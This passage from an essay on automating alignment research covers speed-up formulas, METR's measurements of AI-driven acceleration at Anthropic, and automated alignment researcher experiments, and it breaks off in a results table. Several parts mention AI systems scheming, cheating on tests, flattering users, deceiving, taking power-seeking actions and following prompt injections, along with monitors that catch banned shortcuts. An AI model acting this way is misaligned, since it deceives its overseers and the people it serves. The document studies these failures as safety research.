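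- Have one AI system argue for a true answer and another for a false one, and see whether a judge who knows nothing about the subject picks the right side.
- Put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether help from an AI system lets them find the mistakes.
- Have a model forecast events that happened after its training data ends.

In each case, the experimenters know the answer but the people being helped do not. If a method works there, researchers have some reason to trust it on questions nobody knows the answer to.

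AI systems could also study how models generalise. If people can grade problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. The result is evidence of how a model trained on levels 1 and 2 would do on level 3. Research on models' internal workings might show whether a model is really trying to give good answers.

The argument is weakest where it moves from questions people can check to questions they cannot. A method that helps physicists with string theory might not help people judge a plan for aligning superintelligence, and Carlsmith concedes that such experiments are harder to run in fields where experts disagree about what good work looks like. A scheming model could also behave well on exactly the questions people can check. Carlsmith sets scheming aside for this part of the argument and returns to it later.

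The plan also fails if people need major conceptual advances before they can build an alignment MVP, because they would have to make those advances without its help. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they don't, just as developers could build an AI system that does physics without doing much physics themselves. But he accepts that showing that an alignment MVP is safe is partly a conceptual task, since somebody has to combine many different pieces of evidence into one estimate of the risk. If the MVP does need major conceptual advances, the early part of the schedule will run at close to human speed.

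### Cotton-Barratt's three kinds of work

In November 2026 Cotton-Barratt proposed dividing work by what it would take to automate each kind. He defines empirical research as designing and running experiments once somebody has decided what to aim for. Conceptual research includes deciding what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure progress. He treats direct work on particular systems as separate from both.

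Cotton-Barratt differs from Carlsmith mainly on metrics. Carlsmith treats lowering a model's rate of cheating as one of the easiest kinds of alignment research to check. Cotton-Barratt would agree, but he classes designing the measure as conceptual research. He acknowledges that the same people now usually do both, and that designing the measure is often the hardest part of an empirical project. He separates them because AI agents could plausibly learn to do the rest of the project before they learn to design the measure. An agent might try two hundred ways of raising an honesty score over a weekend, but it could not learn from the scores whether the test measures honesty.

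Cotton-Barratt's division is the more useful of the two for scheduling. A planner who lists "reduce deception" as a single empirical project will expect it to go quickly, and may discover only later that the researchers are waiting for a better test. If the planner lists the test separately, that delay is visible from the start.

He also does not consider it a priority to speed up building the skills needed for empirical alignment research, because they are largely the same as those needed for capability research and developers will build them anyway. He thinks it may be more useful to work out which numbers the automated researchers should be trying to improve. Carlsmith calls automating empirical alignment research a huge win in itself. The two views are compatible, since this automation can be very valuable even if developers would achieve it without extra help.

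Cotton-Barratt warns that developers may be better at aligning a model than at measuring how aligned it is. Suppose a team's best guess about how to train a model is sound, but its honesty test rewards vague answers. If the team lets AI agents adjust the training to maximise the test score, the model could end up less honest than if the team had ignored the test. He thinks empirical research and direct work should keep AI systems safe for long enough to automate conceptual research. In his view, automating conceptual research well would more or less solve the problem, because the AI systems could then prepare to automate the other two kinds of work and judge how far to trust the results.

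### What mathematics shows about formal research

Mathematics provides the best evidence so far of what happens when AI systems do research that a computer can check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an unreleased model. The release contained 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

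That is a success rate of around 9%, even counting partial solutions. This rate is fine when a computer can check the answers, because failed attempts use only computing power, but it would be close to useless if an expert had to read all 4,000 attempts.

OpenAI supplied complete proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, for about 42% of the results, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* four days after the release. OpenAI warned that results without a complete Lean proof might contain errors. It withdrew the first manuscripts within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One manuscript had a wrong plus or minus sign, which invalidated its argument and affected two related papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians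 concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. It said that its own audit had found the problems, as Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* noted.

Outside mathematicians have worked through the release much more slowly. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*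 (2026) reported. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Those would help a planner see which kinds of problem the method cannot handle.

Some of the writing is very hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

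The most important result in the release has been examined more closely. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced, and rules out zeros in a large region where mathematicians had been unable to exclude them. Leech and colleagues report that the result has a Lean proof and that someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. According to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech said in October that he believed a weaker version of the result, set out in a separate manuscript, was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it.

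A larger result followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He published 17 million lines of Lean but no ordinary paper. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several checking programs, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. People expected to spend months working out why the proof works.

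The releases suggest that once somebody has written down a precise statement, AI systems can now find and check proofs much faster than people can understand them. That would remove a major bottleneck from formal alignment research but do little for most of the field, where nobody has yet written down a precise statement to prove.

### A correct proof of the wrong property

Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the code, but people still have to check that those describe what they care about. According to Leech and colleagues, four days after OpenAI's October release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

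This is fairly easy for the zeta function. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses a definition from Lean's standard mathematical library, so an expert can read it and see what it means. OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows that problems can arise even in mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen believes the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs. The mismatch is probably harmless here, but it means the Lean check is not evidence for the argument in the paper.

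A correct proof can also be less original than people think, and proof checkers don't detect this. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each with a Lean proof. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

The problem is much worse in alignment, because the aims are harder to define. For example, the agent in the table must never delete a user's files without permission. An engineer might write this as "the agent never calls the delete command unless the permission setting is on", and an AI system might prove it. The agent could still overwrite every file with an empty one, or turn on the permission setting without asking the user. The engineer can add conditions that rule out both, but no proof can show that the list of conditions is complete.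 The proof also describes a simplified version of the computer, so it may not hold if the real machine behaves differently.

"Never deceive the user" is even harder to formalize, because there is no standard definition of deception to borrow. Choosing the theorem is therefore conceptual research, for the same reason Cotton-Barratt gives for metrics. If AI systems can produce proofs in very little time, most of the time in formal alignment research will go into deciding what to prove.

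### Whether capability research is easier to automate

Another reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that capability research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. If a company's capability research goes wrong, the company will eventually see this in an objective measure such as revenue, whereas people can assess alignment only with their own judgement, which may be faulty. Capability researchers can also recover from failure and try again, but a serious mistake in aligning a very powerful system might be permanent. The reader added that if capability research does have this inherent advantage, putting more effort into automating alignment research won't remove it.

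Recent results in mathematics make this worry more pressing. Zvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the proof should work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Understanding AI is more cautious and says the ability may not extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and coding. Even on that view, capability research would benefit, because so much of it is coding.

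The gap probably exists but may be small enough to manage, which is the best answer to the objection. Revenue is a poor guide to everyday research, because it arrives months late and reflects hundreds of decisions at once. Capability researchers mostly rely on test scores, and AI systems already cheat on the kind of coding tasks their work involves. An AI system that flatters its users could also mislead a company about its plan for building AGI. Carlsmith expects such problems to slow capability research too, and companies to work hard on them for commercial reasons. Any solutions should also help with empirical alignment research, which uses similar skills and experiments.

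Researchers can try again after most failures in alignment research as well. If an experiment on a small model goes wrong, they lose a few days. But if a developer builds or releases a dangerous system because flawed research suggested it was safe, the mistake may be impossible to undo. Developers decide whether to build or release a system far less often than they run experiments, so they can check each decision much more thoroughly.

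The answer is weakest on timing. Carlsmith worries that companies might automate capability research first and learn to evaluate less measurable work only later, when their systems are more powerful and more likely to scheme. They might also accept a level of error in capability research that would be disastrous in an argument that a system is safe. Carlsmith also agreed with the reader that the gap may be inherent in the two kinds of research, and better methods can't rule that out.

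Developers can still control how fast they let capabilities advance. If AI systems sped up capability research tenfold and conceptual alignment research only twofold, a developer would have to hold capability research to a fifth of its possible speed to keep the two in their present proportion. Few companies would do that alone while their competitors carried on, so Carlsmith and the reader both think that norms and laws will probably have to play a part.

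## Calculating the speed-up

Faster thinking shortens only part of a research project, so to predict when the project will finish, a planner has to split it into parts and estimate how much AI speeds up each one.

### A single chain of work

Suppose the steps of a project must happen in order and take T₀ years in total at the current pace. If one kind of work, such as running experiments, takes up a share fᵢ of that time, it lasts fᵢ × T₀ years. If AI makes it sᵢ times as fast, it lasts fᵢ × T₀ ÷ sᵢ years. Adding up all the kinds of work gives the new total:

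T = T₀ × Σ(fᵢ / sᵢ)

This is a version of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it.

The table applies the formula to 25 years of serial work, the length of the long pieces in Soares's toy model. It assumes that AI makes thinking 30 times as fast and experiments 3 times as fast, while people review results at their present speed. In the first case, review takes up 5% of the original time and thinking 80%. In the second, review takes up 20% and thinking 65%. All these numbers are guesses, meant to show how the calculation behaves.

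| Kind of work | 5% review: years before | Years after | 20% review: years before | Years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking (30 times as fast) | 20 | 0.7 | 16.25 | 0.5 |
| Experiments (3 times as fast) | 3.75 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| Human review (no faster) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | about 3.2 | 25 | about 6.8 |

The compression factor is 7.9 in the first case and 3.7 in the second. Both are far below 30, although thinking took up most of the original time.

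Even infinitely fast thinking would save only another eight months in the first case, because experiments and review would still take 2.5 years. Doubling the speed-up of thinking from 30x to 60x would save four months, whereas doubling the speed of either experiments or review would save more than seven. A planner who has already made thinking much faster should therefore spend any additional money on speeding up experiments or review.

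A plan is impossible if it needs a compression factor above 1 ÷ f, where f is the share of the work that AI does not speed up at all. If that share is human review, taking 20% of the time, the limit is 5, however good the AI researchers are.

### Estimating the shares

A research team could estimate the shares by keeping a daily log of what each project is waiting for. But today's logs probably understate how much review the work of AI researchers will need. When a scientist runs her own experiment, she checks it as she goes, and the log records most of that as thinking. If an AI agent runs it, she has to work out what the agent did before she can judge the result.

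Institutions also add delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine. The US drug regulator held a key meeting on authorising it almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the rules require at least 15 days' public notice. The paper compares a tenfold acceleration to living through technological change at its normal speed while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At a compression factor of 8, a safety committee that meets once a month would have eight months' worth of research to consider at every meeting.

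They also expect the speed-up to differ between fields. AI should help most where researchers can make progress by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. Alignment research includes both kinds of work, such as computer-checked proofs and experiments on pre-training data.

The formula assumes that the parts do not overlap and that AI researchers follow the same steps as people. Either assumption may be wrong. If people could review each result while the next experiment ran, the first case would take about 1.9 years instead of 3.2. AI researchers might also need only half as many experiments if they thought carefully about each one, which would save more than seven months. But if one attempt in five failed review and the researchers had to repeat it, each step would take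 1.25 attempts on average and the total would rise to about 4 years.

### Adding more copies

So far, the calculation has only made each researcher faster. Developers can also run many copies of an AI researcher, and economists often describe the effect with a power law:

output of N researchers = N^λ × output of one researcher

The exponent λ (lambda) is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles their output, and lower if they duplicate each other's work or lose time coordinating. Running 10,000 copies of an AI researcher produces 100 times as much as running one if λ is 0.5, but only about 16 times as much if λ is 0.3. Both values are assumptions, so a planner should try several values.

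These figures are easy to misuse because they compare 10,000 copies with a single researcher. An alignment field of 600 people would need six million researchers to multiply its workforce by 10,000. If 10,000 AI researchers, each as productive as a person, joined those 600, the workforce would be about 18 times as large. Output would rise to 4.2 times its current level at λ = 0.5 and 2.4 times at λ = 0.3.

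Making researchers think faster helps more than adding researchers. At λ = 0.5, thirty times as many researchers would get about 5.5 times as much thinking done, while the same researchers thinking thirty times as fast would get thirty times as much done, because there would be no extra colleagues to coordinate with and no extra duplication of work.

The estimated length of a whole research programme is the time needed for the parallel work or for the longest chain, whichever is longer. Suppose the remaining work would take 54 years at the current pace. If 10,000 AI researchers join 600 people, all working at human speed, the field needs about 13 years at λ = 0.5. If every researcher also becomes 7.9 times as fast, as in the first case in the table, that falls to about 1.6 years. But a chain that takes 25 years at the current pace would still take 3.2 years, so adding more copies would not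 shorten the programme.

### A ceiling on how many can work at once

Under a power law, enough researchers could finish the work in any length of time, however short. Even at λ = 0.3, 10²⁰ copies would do 25 years of research in 13 minutes. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he asks readers to imagine trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers would manage this in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, and it will probably take several rounds before the factory produces robots faster.

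He therefore adds a second quantity, "parallelization technology", to the model. It includes whatever lets researchers divide up work, do the pieces at the same time and put the results together. A good simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once. The agent teams that Anthropic has developed, in which many AI agents coordinate on one project, also count. In Trammell's model, the useful research effort is either the effort available or the effort that current parallelization technology can absorb, whichever is smaller.

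Trammell sees two main obstacles in AI research. Some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs but do not make any single run much faster. Researchers also need plans that do not duplicate each other, and they have to learn from one another's results. AI researchers have an advantage here because a new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, without years of education. But copies tend to share biases, so Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

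The long-run outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, Trammell's model gives the same result as the usual ones, in which AI research can accelerate explosively. If it improves more slowly than the supply but faster than AI technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

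Trammell does not claim to know which of these will happen, and he says that hardly anyone has studied the question. His argument has a more immediate use for someone planning a few years of alignment research. Before buying computing power for a million copies, they can find out how many copies their present tools can keep usefully busy. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The results would also give an estimate of λ:

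λ = log(ratio of outputs) ÷ log(ratio of group sizes)

If a hundred agents achieved twice as much as ten, λ would be about 0.3 over that range. If a thousand agents did no better than a hundred, the group would have reached its ceiling. The same test on a conceptual problem would be much less informative, because people would have trouble measuring the output.

### Whether computing power caps the gain

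AI researchers need chips both to think and to run experiments. If an organisation used all its chips to run the researchers, it would have none left to test their ideas. This has led to a dispute about how much research can speed up with a fixed supply of computing power.

People who expect a rapid acceleration point to a feedback loop. Better algorithms let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Sceptics reply that the researchers cannot tell whether an algorithm is better without testing it, and that some effects appear only in very large training runs. How much this matters depends on whether researchers can substitute extra thinking for experiments, for example by finding a way to learn as much from a small training run as from a large one.

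A standard formula from economics shows why the disagreement is so hard to settle. Let L be research labour and C computing power, both set to 1 today and given equal weight:

output = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ (rho) is below zero, neither labour (L) nor computing power (C) is much use without the other. If C stays at 1, output cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however large L becomes. This limit is 2 at ρ = −1 and 32 at ρ = −0.2, although in the second case a hundred times as much labour would raise output only about sixfold. At ρ = 0 there is no limit. Two people with slightly different estimates of ρ can therefore reach very different conclusions about automated research. Past experience provides little evidence about ρ, because AI developers usually increased their staff and computing power together.

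METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic. It saw no sign of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But its understanding of the obstacles changed several times, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks before publication, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

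METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it found, but this doesn't show that research can accelerate on a fixed number of chips. That question is still open for alignment teams, which may have to work with a fixed amount of compute even while the rest of the company gets more. As Carlsmith mentions, many alignment experiments are fairly small, which gives these teams an advantage.

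### Doing tasks and doing research

An AI system can complete many tasks, and even write most of a company's code, without making the company's research much faster. Readers therefore need to know what each published measurement counts.

METR's time horizons measure how long a task an AI model can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The 50% horizon is the length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

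That gap matters for serial research. If ten steps depend on one another and an agent has an 80% chance of getting each one right, it has an 11% chance of getting them all right without help. At 50% per step, the chance is about one in a thousand. Checks between steps raise these odds considerably, but a person or a system has to do the checking. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends the 80% figure for deciding how much work to hand to an agent without review.

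The tests mostly involve software engineering, where an agent can often verify its own work. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but this set soon became too easy for newer models too, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Even a reliable horizon would not measure how much faster a laboratory works. A model that can do a task that takes a person two days might finish it in ten minutes or in a day, and the task might not have been holding up other work.

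AI companies have reported how much of their research AI already does. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and choose the research priorities. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If 26% of a serial project took no time at all, the whole project would be only 1.35 times as fast.

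METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI models as assistants, although it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more (*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, The Indian Express). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention but may be able to soon (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, The Straits Times).

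### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

The simplest way to measure how AI affects researchers' speed is to ask them, but their answers can be badly wrong. In 2025, METR gave 16 experienced programmers real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well and randomly decided for which tasks they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they believed it had made them 20% faster, according to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*. Most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old models, so the slowdown is no guide to current tools, but the programmers' mistaken estimates are still a reason to distrust surveys.

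In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. On average they answered 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own employees gave lower answers than any other group, and METR suspects this is because they had the earlier gap between belief and reality in mind.

Informal polls at Anthropic gave far higher figures. In October, employees with access to its most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive, about double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's.

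The formula shows that the overall speed-up could be much smaller than 12 even if that figure is accurate. If AI made 55% of the work on a serial project 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the project would take about half as long. This is only one possible explanation, and the employees may have overestimated.

Anthropic has relied on such surveys when judging risk. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR later found signs of such acceleration.

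### Measured progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure progress rather than activity. METR had access to test scores for released and unreleased models and to data on computing power and staffing, and it interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

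The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

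The estimated speed-up also depends on which models are included. thezvi reports that Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes new models Anthropic has not released. Someone who saw only the public models could easily have missed part of the acceleration.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI assistance, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. This fits Todd's argument in May, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain the jump in capability that came with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how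 much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The result might be too high. The index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, which are also the easiest for developers to train a model on. In a separate study of the wider field, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of its four measures. The exception was a test that gives a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. None of this rules out a figure above 2, and another wave of automation could raise it.

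Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic removed most of the material METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which depended on missing evidence.

### When Anthropic's threshold counts as met

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects two years' worth of baseline progress in a single year, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and continuing the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration. The policy states that this is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

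In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was less than twofold. Its private estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the twofold threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The September figure of at least 1.5 did not establish a sustained doubling either.

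Anthropic's position then changed quickly. On 2 November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it said that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, but that it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

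Relying on expectations makes sense because test scores are available only after the research that produced them. Anthropic told investors that in the past it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test score, and Zinner points out that the company has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. The November decision is therefore good evidence that Anthropic expects capability research to speed up, but it adds little to METR's estimate of how much that research has already sped up.

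### From capability progress to alignment progress

None of these measurements shows how fast alignment research is moving. Time horizons measure which tasks a model can do, and the index of work that Claude "leads" measures who is doing the work. METR's estimate measures progress in making models more capable, but a model can gain ten points on the Epoch index while researchers learn nothing new about whether it is scheming.

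Some of the acceleration probably carries over, since empirical alignment research needs many of the same skills as capability research. Suppose AI has made half of alignment research twice as fast and has not helped with the other half. Alignment research as a whole would then be 1.33 times as fast, and work that would take 54 years at the current pace would take about 40. If capability research had also become twice as fast, the field would make only eight months' worth of alignment progress for every year's worth of capability progress.

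A planner could replace these guesses with a rough measurement. Experts would write down twenty open alignment questions, agree on what would count as an answer to each, and estimate how many the field would settle in a year without AI. If they expected six and a separate panel judged a year later that researchers had settled nine, the compression factor for that year would be about 1.5. Experts may misjudge the normal pace, and researchers will probably answer the easiest questions first, so the result would need a wide margin of error. The method would also be limited to questions whose answers people can already judge.

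## Delegating research that can be measured

In 2026 Anthropic ran two experiments in which AARs worked on alignment problems where progress had a numerical score. The experiments are the best evidence so far of how much faster AI systems can do this kind of research. They also show how much work people have to do before an AAR can start.

### The working loop

In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues gave five AARs, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, the same failure to fix in a small AI model. Before they started, four other agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey, with a recipe for each method they found. Each AAR then repeated the following steps:

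1. It read the survey, its own notes and the other AARs' results, searched the web again and ranked a few possible methods.
2. It wrote a short paper on its first choice, explaining the method and why it might work. The AAR could not edit this paper later to fit the result.
3. One AI monitor read the code and looked for banned shortcuts, such as training on test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. Another checked that the paper matched the code.
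4. Once the monitors approved the method, the AAR trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a high-end AI chip.
5. A separate program tested the trained model and returned overall scores, without revealing any test questions.
6. The AAR posted its score and code on a shared forum and started again.

A run ended after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores stopped improving.

The April experiment gave the AARs more freedom. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* reports that, during development, a fixed sequence of steps made the AARs perform worse. Without one, they tested ideas using little compute before committing to a full training run. Giving each AAR a different, deliberately vague starting point also helped, because otherwise they soon converged on a few similar approaches.

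In August, Chen and colleagues started each of five AARs with a different human idea for making a model resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training). The AARs tried a wider range of methods at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts and the final scores were no better. A planner who wants varied research may have to enforce variety throughout a run.

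### What people have to fix beforehand

An AAR needs a target narrow enough to measure. For hallucination, Chen and colleagues required a model answering from a document to claim only what the document supports and still be useful. Without the usefulness requirement, a model could succeed by refusing to answer.

They also had to choose the score. For each benchmark (a standard test with a fixed scoring method), they measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

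headroom closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

If training raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9 out of 1, it closes 75% of the headroom. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and its overall score was the geometric mean of the headroom closed on each. A method that closed 75% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would have an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of zero. The AARs therefore had to improve the model's score on every benchmark.

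For each failure, people chose another benchmark and hid it from the AARs. It had to measure the same kind of failure in a new setting. For example, a held-out benchmark for prompt injection tested whether a model using software tools would follow instructions an attacker had hidden in the data. File permissions kept the AARs from reading the held-out questions.

People checked each candidate benchmark by reading about 25 questions and 25 model responses to see whether the answer key was right and the test provoked the behaviour. They also set the computing budget and chose models with enough room to improve.

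The last safeguard was a check that training had not damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. The check was weak because, with only 200 to 300 questions per test, a score usually had to fall by 11 to 13 points before a method failed. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop could be noise, but if the ten results were independent, all ten would fall by chance only about one time in a thousand. Ruling out such side effects requires larger tests.

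### April 2026: weak models supervising strong ones

The April experiment studied a small-scale version of a central alignment problem: how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model stood in for the people and taught a stronger one. The AARs had to find training methods that would make the strong model better than its teacher, despite the teacher's many mistakes.

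The measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score of a student trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% if it learned from correct answers. A student that reaches 75% with only the weak teacher's help has a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

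The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AARs, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days. Their 800 hours of combined work cost about $18,000, or $22 per AAR-hour.

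If the human researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the time the AARs had. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid human researchers in August, that time would have cost almost $17,000, so the AARs got a much better result for similar money. The AARs could also invent new methods, while the researchers only tuned old ones.

The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high as well. The AARs could submit answers as often as they liked and see the score each time, so they chose methods partly by how well those methods did on the final test. Results on new tasks are better evidence. Anthropic reported that the best method scored 0.94 on judging solutions to math problems and 0.47 on judging code, with the latter still twice the human baseline. Another leading method scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse at code.

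The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the only attempt to use the April results in a real product. It raised the score by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the AARs' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues the method had scored 0.78. The method estimates which of the teacher's answers are likely to be wrong and corrects them using the strong model's own preferences. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct many of them. The researchers tried only a simple way of eliciting the preferences and suspect that a better one might work.

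### August 2026: ten known failures

The August study applied AARs to ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already know how to test for. Its first version, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version narrows the claim by dropping "Reliably" from the title and specifying "Well-Characterized" failures. The abstract now says that the methods "largely" preserve general capability and that the human researchers' ideas were one-shot.

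| Failure | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed | Hours until the AARs beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal and ignores what the user wants | 96% | 0 |
| Deception | Says things it knows are false when under pressure | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 14.5 |
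| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% | no human ideas |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% | no human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | no human ideas |
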